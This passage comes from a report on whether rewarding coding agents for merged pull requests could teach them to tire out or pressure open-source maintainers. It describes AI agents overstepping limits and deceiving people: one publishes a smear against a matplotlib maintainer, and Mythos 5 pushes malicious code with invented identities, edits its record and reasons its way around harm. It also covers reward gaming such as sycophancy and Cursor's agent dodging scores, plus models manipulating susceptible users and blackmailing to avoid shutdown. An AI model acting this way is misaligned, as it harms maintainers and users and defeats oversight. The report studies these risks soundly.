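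The most detailed recent survey comes from paid developers. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 at one large software company. Between 242 and 322 people answered each question about changes since AI-assisted coding arrived:

| Experience | More than before | Less than before |
|---|---|---|
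| Changes that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Code that is subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Descriptions that lack needed context | 20% | 47% |

In addition, 56% agreed that reviewing drained them more than before, and 24% disagreed. The last row of the table shows the only clear improvement, but better descriptions also have a drawback if reviewers have less time to check the code against them.

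Developers who used AI to help them review did not report less difficulty keeping up, perhaps because those with the most reviews were the most likely to try it. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that GitHub maintainers handled about 10% more requests and 14% more comments per request after adopting an AI reviewer.

### Approval without reading

Many small decisions can wear people down, just as a few large ones can. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's coding agent used to ask the user's permission before running each command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a session where one of the commands they were asked to approve had been replaced with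 a plainly dangerous one. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published the result to promote an automatic check that replaces these requests, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. A maintainer has more to lose and usually more to read. In ordinary use, people approved 97% of single commands but rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they do not approve everything by reflex. Maintainers probably review a pull request that changes a project's design as carefully as people review a plan, but they may pay less attention to the twentieth small fix of the day.

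Direct evidence from pull requests is mixed. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents in 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

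Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals better than justified trust does, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But justified trust could produce the same pattern, since reviewers who find fewer problems in a patch will approve it more readily and comment on it less. The agents improved during 2025, and the study didn't measure code quality. The median wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which fits a growing backlog but doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

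*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found instead that review increased over time. In the public projects it examined, the share of merged agent requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human requests. Some of those reviews came from the person who had started the agent. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the comparison between agents and people can reverse depending on whether that person is counted as a reviewer or as the author.

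A recorded review may also involve no human reading. Among reviewed agent requests in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 58% were reviewed only by other agents and 8% only by people. Agents were also the only reviewers for 53% of reviewed human requests in the same projects. These figures understate human checking because maintainers can read a patch without leaving a comment. Merge speed is a better clue to whether a person read the patch. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 57.7% of merged agent requests were merged within six minutes of opening, although many were probably merged by the operators who had asked for the work.

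Reviewers say they are stricter with AI. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 43.9% of 239 practitioners said they would block an AI-written request if they still had doubts, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found that participants spent more time on human-written code when the researchers had labelled it as AI-written, but did not examine it more critically. They had up to ten minutes for about 77 lines. A maintainer with 500 open requests rarely has that long, which makes it harder to act on an intention to be strict.

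### Sending a patch again

An agent can also gain from repetition if every reviewer stays as careful as before. Suppose a wrong patch has a 0.2 chance of passing one review, as in the earlier example. The chance that five independent reviews all stop it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that it gets through at least once is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Real tries are not independent. A maintainer who refused a patch may recognise it when it is sent again, mention it to colleagues or ban the account. Some patches are also so obviously wrong that nobody would merge them, however often the agent sent them. The table keeps the average chance of a merge on the first try at 0.2 and varies only what happens afterwards.

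| Assumption | Chance of a merge within five tries |
|---|---|
| Every try is independent | 67% |
| Half of wrong patches have a 0.4 chance each time, and half have none | 46% |
| Each refusal halves the next chance | 34% |
| The project bans the account after one refusal | 20% |

These assumptions are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the reviewers' memory. Real resubmissions can also differ from the original, because an agent can use the maintainer's objections either to correct the fault or to remove only the part that the maintainer noticed. At Mozilla, reviews missed slightly fewer bugs when the author had submitted the patch several times, so persistence seems to have been associated with better checking in that project. An agent that sends the same kind of weak change to many projects faces less resistance, because their maintainers seldom discuss submissions with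 each other. Lamb saw several accounts that had sent requests to more than 20 projects within 30 days.

Whether repeated requests raise the agent's reward depends as much on how the developer counts them as on how the maintainers react. If each request is rewarded separately, the average reward per request stays at 0.2. If the agent earns 1 as soon as any version merges, five independent tries raise the expected reward from 0.2 to 0.67. An agent that stops at the first merge or the fifth refusal collects about 2.7 refusals on average, so a penalty of 0.25 for each refusal would cancel that expected reward. The same penalty would also discourage the agent from revising a good patch that a maintainer had refused by mistake.

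### What a reward for merges could teach

An agent would not need a plan to exhaust anyone. Training could reinforce several habits simply because requests that showed them merged more often:

- Sending many small requests. If every merge earns 1, correcting five typos separately pays five times as much as fixing one serious bug.
- Replying at once to every comment. The reply costs the agent almost nothing, and it returns the work to the maintainer while a merge is still possible.
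- Resubmitting after a refusal, perhaps with a new title or a slightly different patch.
- Choosing projects with few reviewers, where requests tend to merge unread.

All of these habits can be useful. Small patches are easier to check, a quick reply can save a maintainer time, and an understaffed project may badly need help. A developer therefore could not remove the problem by penalising the habits. The harm comes from the volume of requests, and from requests nobody on the sender's side has checked.

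People already use agents in these ways without any such training. Neil's three spelling corrections and the instant replies at DataFusion are examples. The operator who sent 240 requests in a week concluded that choosing projects more carefully would be worthwhile. Newman and colleagues interviewed a developer who had blocked a request and received a very similar one a month later. In their survey, though, more people said repeated mistakes had become less common than more common.

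The motives seem mostly ordinary. Maintainers quoted by Afroz and colleagues blame bounties and the wish for an impressive GitHub profile, and Lamb believes most of the people involved mean well. No study has yet shown an agent learning through training to exploit a reviewer's fatigue. The current flood shows that the opportunity exists and how it burdens volunteers, but it is not evidence that training on merges caused the flood.

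Training also may not teach an agent to tire reviewers on purpose if each request is rewarded separately. Suppose the agent's first 40 requests exhaust a maintainer, who then merges the forty-first without reading it. As with building trust, the first 40 get no credit for that merge. An agent could more easily learn which patches get past an already tired reviewer, because the reward comes within a single request. Deliberate flooding becomes more likely if the developer rewards total merges over weeks, or if an operator chooses prompts by that total.

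Exhausted maintainers may also merge fewer patches. In the earlier example, where the merge rate starts at 50%, suppose fatigue raises the share of wrong patches that maintainers merge from 20% to 30% but lowers the share of correct ones from 80% to 60%. The merge rate then falls to 45%, so the agent earns less reward even though more of its wrong patches are merged.

Fatigue probably affects reviewers differently depending on whether they can refuse or ignore a request. An employee has to deal with a colleague's request eventually, and approving it is the quickest way to do so. A volunteer can close or ignore a stranger's request, as Neil did with his three and as Lamb now does more readily. The fall in merge rates for one-time contributors fits that response. Flooding a project might therefore get an agent trained on volunteers' decisions shut out, unless it could first earn a reputation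 there or find a maintainer who no longer reads what other agents have approved.

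## Have agents put pressure on maintainers who refused their code?

Closing a request saves a volunteer's time only if the requester accepts the decision. In 2026, one agent published an attack on the character of a maintainer who had closed its request. Another invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting malicious code. Both attempts failed. Nobody has reported that a developer trained either agent with a reward for merges, so the cases show what agents can do but are only indirect evidence of what such a reward would teach them.

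### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is the most widely used Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Most of what people know about the first case comes from a series of posts by Scott Shambaugh, one of Matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, starting with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). After a surge of weak AI-written contributions, the project had adopted a rule requiring a person who understands the changes to vouch for any new code.

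In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, opened a pull request to speed up a small part of matplotlib. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software released about two weeks earlier that lets people give an AI agent a personality and have it work across the internet from their own computers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the pull request answered an issue labelled "Good first issue", which projects use for beginners' tasks. Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, had found the improvement himself, and had spent longer describing and measuring it than the fix would have taken him, so that a newcomer could learn from it. He thought that effort would be wasted on an agent, and he closed the pull request.

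The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that it had just published, with Shambaugh's name in the title. In the post, the agent blamed the refusal on prejudice, insecurity and a wish to protect his position. It had gone through his past contributions to support a charge of hypocrisy and had also searched for personal information about him elsewhere online. Some of the details in the post were false.

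A second post, *Two Hours of War* (crabby-rathbun, 2026), said the agent would watch whether Shambaugh responded, consider appealing to matplotlib's other maintainers, and record future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors. Shambaugh knows of no further attacks, and the agent apologised in the discussion of the request and in another post. But the original attack stayed online, and *Report 6870* (2026), the AI Incident Database's copy of Shambaugh's account, says the agent kept sending requests to other projects.

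Matplotlib never merged the patch. Its maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to be worth having. But they had first refused the patch because an agent sent it, regardless of the quality of the code. An agent can't overcome that kind of refusal by fixing the patch, as it could after a failed test. It can give up, argue, appeal to somebody else or hide who wrote the patch. Such refusals are fairly common, as maintainers' reasons for closing "slop" requests showed.

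The attack did some harm even though it failed. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly in places that linked directly to its post. He was unusually well prepared. He already knew the author was an agent, had removed his personal details from data brokers' records, and could spend hours that day writing a reply. A maintainer with less time might have found it easier to merge the patch.

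### How much the agent did on its own

The agent's operator came forward anonymously several days later. The operator's statement, which Shambaugh published, called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything it did. The switching also makes it hard to trace the attack to one model, let alone to how that model was trained.

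The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them, open pull requests and blog about the work. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. One line of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the operator probably left out a "not". After the agent reported the hostile reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes the operator's apology, which applied only "if" the experiment had personally harmed Shambaugh.

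The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to hold strong opinions, champion free speech, not back down when right, and not let anyone bully it. The only firm limits were a crude instruction not to be obnoxious and a ban on leaking private information. The file contained nothing about retaliation or merge rates. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was, since people usually need elaborate tricks to make a model behave this badly. The file also included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

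Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without its operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person posing as an agent wrote it or prompted a chatbot to write it. The activity record he compiled with a reader's help shows that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. The two long posts appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them.

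This is good evidence that software wrote and published the attack, but weaker evidence about whose idea it was. An agent on a schedule works through the night whether or not someone sent it an instruction that evening. The operator, who remains anonymous, could have sent an instruction at any time and has an interest in playing down their part. No record of their messages to the agent is public. The agent later commented that it had received guidance about arguing with maintainers only after the incident, but in the same comment it confused itself with its operator.

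Shambaugh argues that it matters less than people think whether the agent acted alone or on its operator's orders, because the attack is alarming either way. That is true of the danger to maintainers, but the difference matters a good deal for training. If the agent acted alone, it turned to personal pressure while trying to get a patch merged, but if it was following orders, it showed only that it would carry out such an order.

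### Invented supporters in a security test

The second case is much better documented because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what advanced AI models can do, ran the agent and kept its records. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts at a hacking exercise in which an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the researchers deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' usual filters against cyber misuse, so the conditions differed from ordinary use.

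In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Almost all came from Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine Mythos 5 runs were involved.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
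| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. After permitted methods failed, the agent guessed that a machine in the test network used software from GitHub, and it chose a project that it thought was the source. The project's developers had no connection with the test. The agent submitted malicious code to the project, researched its maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code.

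XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that after an outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious, the agent called the problem an honest mistake and pretended to correct it while trying to add the malicious code again. Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) reports that the agent also complained that the warning was unfair. AISI found that the agent had edited its earlier activity to look harmless and had considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the request. AISI's published accounts do not name the maintainer, and it is unclear whether this person was a volunteer.

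AISI found no evidence of real harm, but judged that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people's vigilance. Automated reviewers might not have been safer, because the agents also tried to influence AI reviewers. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic found such attempts in five of the other eight Mythos 5 runs.

The task was part of the cause. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly barred the agent from the part of the network it needed, which made the task nearly impossible to complete within the rules. AISI thinks that such tasks push models toward breaking rules, but some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. XenoSpectrum reports that in 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with the faulty instructions, the model tried the forbidden route anyway. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving outsiders, because this had seemed unnecessary for models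 with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend.

An agent told to get a patch merged into a project that accepts no AI-written code also faces a nearly impossible task, because it has no permitted way to succeed. An operator who never read the project's rules may not realise this. For Mythos 5, approval of the code was only a step toward the data it had to find, whereas a reward for merges would make approval the goal.

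### Why the model kept going

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, the case would reveal little about how it treats people it knows to be real. AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the incident in October 2026, and AISI tested this explanation directly in its analysis.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task from just before the agent submitted the malicious code. This time another program simulated the results of the agent's actions, so nothing reached the real internet. Long tasks exceed what a model can process at once, so an agent works partly from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with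 no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it direct questions.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 acknowledged more than half the time, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added to the summary an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A simple mistake about who the maintainer was therefore can't explain the behaviour.

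Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning". When asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave invalid reasons, and every one they identified supported the conclusion that the person was simulated. One was that the maintainer's profile invited contributions, which is normal in open source. They suspect that training had favoured reasoning that let the model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supported it. They call their evidence for this indirect, because they lacked details of how Anthropic had trained the model.

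If that suspicion is right, rewarding merges could encourage the same kind of reasoning, since it also reinforces an outcome regardless of the reasoning behind it. An agent might reach the convenient conclusion that a maintainer is biased or has misunderstood the patch. The matplotlib agent's accusation of prejudice would fit this pattern, but a blog post is not enough evidence to show that the agent reasoned this way.

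Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often other models would attack an outside project. They ran each exercise several times, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task:

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
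| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

These percentages measure attempts to deliver malicious code, which did not always involve pressuring a reviewer. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs and influenced a simulated human reviewer in 6%. Most of its runs ended early for lack of space, and those rates might have been higher otherwise.

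The results for GPT-6 Astra are hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning included a correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have behaved differently than it would with real people. The attacks were still outside its instructions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that the model attacked outside projects more often than its OpenAI predecessors, so newer models are not consistently safer in this respect.

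### Better training or awareness of a test?

Both analyses found that Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI's researchers do not rule that out, but they think the newer models may have recognised the test. The possibility of an alignment test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. It appeared much more often in the newer Anthropic models' reasoning, and models that suspect such a test generally do not attack.

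The models' stated reasons for holding back partly support Anthropic's explanation. Mythos 5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, such as not being able to open an account, while Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. But a model that suspected its conduct was being tested might give the same reasons. Anthropic knows more than AISI about how it trained these models, but it also has an interest in crediting the training.

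The two explanations could both be true, but they have different consequences for maintainers. Better training should also protect maintainers in real discussions, while caution that depends on suspecting a test might disappear when an agent works on an ordinary project. AISI has given METR access to the records for an independent review.

Similar concerns predate both cases. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic had reported experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. Those scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had called them extremely unlikely. The AISI exercise was also artificial, but it involved a real maintainer.

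### The pressure on the xz maintainer

People had pressured a maintainer this way before, and it had worked. For years, Lasse Collin was the main maintainer of xz, data-compression software that most Linux systems include, and he worked on it unpaid. In late 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. During 2022, other accounts complained on the project's public mailing list that progress was too slow and urged Collin to let somebody else take over.

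Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. One account expressed sympathy, then suggested again that he hand over part of the work. Collin gradually gave Tan more control, including the right to publish new versions. Two versions released in early 2024 contained a backdoor that could have given an attacker access to many Linux machines. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found it that March while investigating why remote logins had become slightly slower.

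Nobody has publicly established who Tan was or proved that the same people ran the accounts that complained. But those accounts had almost no history elsewhere and all favoured the same outcome, so most observers believe they were coordinated.

The campaign differed from both agents' attempts in ways that probably helped it succeed. The complaints were plausible because releases were slow, and Tan's useful work offered a tired volunteer some relief. The matplotlib agent instead insulted a maintainer who had a clear policy and support from colleagues. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code for review within days, whereas Tan first spent about two years earning trust.

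An agent could imitate much of the xz campaign with little effort. Mythos 5 kept up several invented identities within one run, and AISI found that later agents discovered and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The campaign's patience may be harder to reproduce, since few agents work on one goal for two years, but an operator could supply the long-term plan and leave the daily messages to agents. Volunteers' growing workload also makes offers of help more tempting.

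### What a reward for merges would do with pressure

Neither patch was merged, so if a developer had been training either agent on merges, the pressure would have earned no reward. Training reinforces pressure only if an agent tries it and it sometimes works better than the alternatives. The reason for the refusal therefore matters, because it affects which alternatives could work.

Suppose a maintainer refuses a patch because of a bug. In this invented example, fixing the bug leads to a merge 30% of the time and pressuring the maintainer leads to one 5% of the time, so training would favour fixing the bug. If the project instead refuses the patch because it accepts no AI-written code, fixing the patch never works, and training would favour pressure even at 5%. An agent could learn from such cases to revise its work after technical objections and to pressure people after other refusals. It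 could appear cooperative in most reviews and still become a problem for projects that refuse AI-written code on principle.

Penalizing an agent when maintainers refuse its code would not reliably remove the incentive to pressure them, since it can also make reversing a refusal more valuable. Basing the reward on months of work would account for the contributions an agent loses if maintainers ban it, but it would also let the agent benefit from a slow pressure campaign like the one against xz.

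Agents would have to pressure maintainers often enough for training on merges to reinforce it. If an agent presses a maintainer after one refusal in a thousand, and this works 5% of the time, 100,000 refusals yield only five merges through pressure. Open personal attacks are probably that rare for most agents, and are likely to backfire. Milder pressure, such as repeated reminders, appeals to other maintainers or complaints about delay, is probably more common before training and less likely to get an agent banned. If training on merges did teach pressure, it would more likely be the milder kind, which is also closer to what worked on the xz maintainer.

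The known cases may make maintainers seem better at resisting pressure than they are. Shambaugh could describe the attack on him because he had refused to give in, and AISI found its incident because its security staff noticed unusual network traffic. A maintainer who gives in to an agent may never mention it. The resulting merge would look like any other to outside researchers, and a training algorithm would treat it like any other. Two failures therefore can't show how often pressure succeeds. Experiments are needed to test whether training can teach agents to apply it, and the ones that have produced manipulation rewarded models for the approval of users, not maintainers.

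## What have systems learned when they were trained on users' approval?

Several companies have trained released products on their users' approval, with mixed results. One autocomplete system learned to interrupt programmers less, while a chatbot learned to flatter people. Researchers have also trained models on simulated users, so that misbehavior wouldn't hurt anyone, and some of those models learned to manipulate the simulated users who were most open to manipulation.

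### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version agreed with users and praised them so readily that OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. Researchers call such excessive agreement and praise sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

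OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

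An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.3 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward makes up 80% of the total and approval the other 20%, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.78 to 0.66. If the main reward's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66.

The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effects of these changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report more bluntly in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

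Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic evaluations. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. The users who got the new version liked it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they were more likely to come back every day. But such tests rely partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the training had rewarded, so the good result was weak evidence that the answers were better. A developer who trained an agent on merges and then judged it by its merge rate would have the same problem.

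Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff had opened a discussion channel about it. OpenAI trusted the favourable figures over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the late-March version the company restored was also too flattering, so the reward added in April can't account for the whole problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI treats users' ratings as a normal part of its training and admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

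Developers can lose users' approval by reducing flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, who rated sycophantic answers as better and placed more trust in the AI that gave them. When OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was cold. By October, the head of ChatGPT was warning staff that the safer version was not connecting with users.

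### Rewarding hearts at Meta

OpenAI did not publish figures on how much other qualities declined when it trained on users' approval, but Meta did. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of a Meta chatbot's messages would get a heart from the user. About one message in a thousand does. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with the same weights on helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts. Each version answered about a million prompts from real users.

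| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores came from another reward model, so they only estimate what users lost. The 9.7% increase is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%, because hearts are rare.

The goodbyes arose because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes kept saying goodbye to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

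The reward model predicted overall approval very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. A critic trained on merges could have the same weakness.

### Accepted edits at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, has trained two products on programmers' reactions. The simpler one, Tab, suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average:

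0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor is a real product that uses the penalty for refusals discussed earlier, although its actual reward also depends on factors such as the suggestion's size.

The training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because each update changes what the model suggests. Cursor therefore releases each version and collects the reactions to it within about two hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so data is plentiful.

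Cursor's resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and programmers would still accept about 25, so rejections would fall from 75 to about 54. That is a clear improvement for the user, although Cursor did not report whether the accepted code was correct.

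Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes on longer tasks. In the five-hour cycle mentioned earlier, Cursor checks that each updated version does no worse on a set of tests before releasing it. Jackson and colleagues report that in A/B tests the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but it is harder to keep an edit in the code through flattery than to get a thumbs-up that way, because users can delete code that doesn't work.

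Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the fixed-format instructions an agent uses to read files and run commands. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained an invalid call, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail, and the failure never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by scoring invalid calls as bad examples.

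The other, subtler problem was that the agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and it lost nothing for code it didn't write. Asking is often the right choice, but the reward never gave the agent a reason to stop. The share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

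Both tricks exploited the way Cursor converted reactions into scores and didn't depend on fooling a user. They also left signs that Cursor could count. Training on merges could have similar gaps, for example if a developer discarded every pull request that failed to build. A convincing wrong patch would be harder to spot because it would count as a success in the merge figures.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people give the feedback, because cheating that passes a benchmark is less likely to satisfy users who are trying to get something done. That is a good argument when users notice the failure. Rewards from tests don't prevent cheating either. Cursor reports unexpected reward hacking in Composer 2.5, which was trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2.

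Users' comments can teach a model more than their clicks. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite unsatisfactory answers using the user's next message, then trained it to favour the rewrite over the original. Average accuracy on four sets of reasoning problems rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The comments came from simulated users, who pointed out where a mistake was without correcting it. The researchers also found that they had to filter out poor examples. Maintainers' review comments contain the same kind of information, which a reward of 1 or 0 leaves out.

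### Simulated users who could be manipulated

Companies have good reason not to find out how far a model would go to please their customers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using simulated users who rewarded harmful answers. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model that initially rarely behaved badly, and trained it in four settings.

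| Setting | What the user wants | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | A ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | An opinion on a disputed question | To agree, however extreme the user's view |

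In each round, the model held conversations with another model, which played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model on both groups before the next round. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also learned it.

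The method, called KTO, learns from ratings of individual answers, so it does not need several answers to the same question. It therefore suits pull requests better than the method described earlier, which compares ten attempts at one task. But it would not remove the differences between strict and lenient projects.

Williams and colleagues first tested a therapy setting in which every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. They considered this unrealistic, so they repeated it with a mixed population in which as few as 2% of users did. The model could read notes that described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. It learned to encourage harmful habits in these users and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice.

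The model could also identify users who could be manipulated without such an obvious description. In another version, the notes differed only in saying that these users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to go by the colour. In a further version, all users began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who could be manipulated and 20% of conversations with other users.

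When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful answer as good for the user. They called this motivated reasoning, a term AISI's researchers later used for Mythos 5. The training involved no written reasoning, so the result supports AISI's suspicion that rewarding outcomes can distort how a model justifies its actions.

Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results:

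- *Adding safety examples.* Ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful answers in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve the model's scores on public tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
- *Filtering the training data.* A second model removed conversations that it judged harmful. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, and the model learned instead to discourage people from booking, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

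Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the harmful behaviour. After training with 2% of users open to manipulation, the model scored about the same as before, probably because the tests did not contain the cues that triggered that behaviour.

The experiments show that a model can learn to single out susceptible people, but not how often this would happen in practice. No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns but saw no significant increase in harm, because training became unstable. A long campaign like the one against the xz maintainer may therefore be harder to learn than manipulation within a single exchange, at least with these methods.

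### Models trained to win an audience

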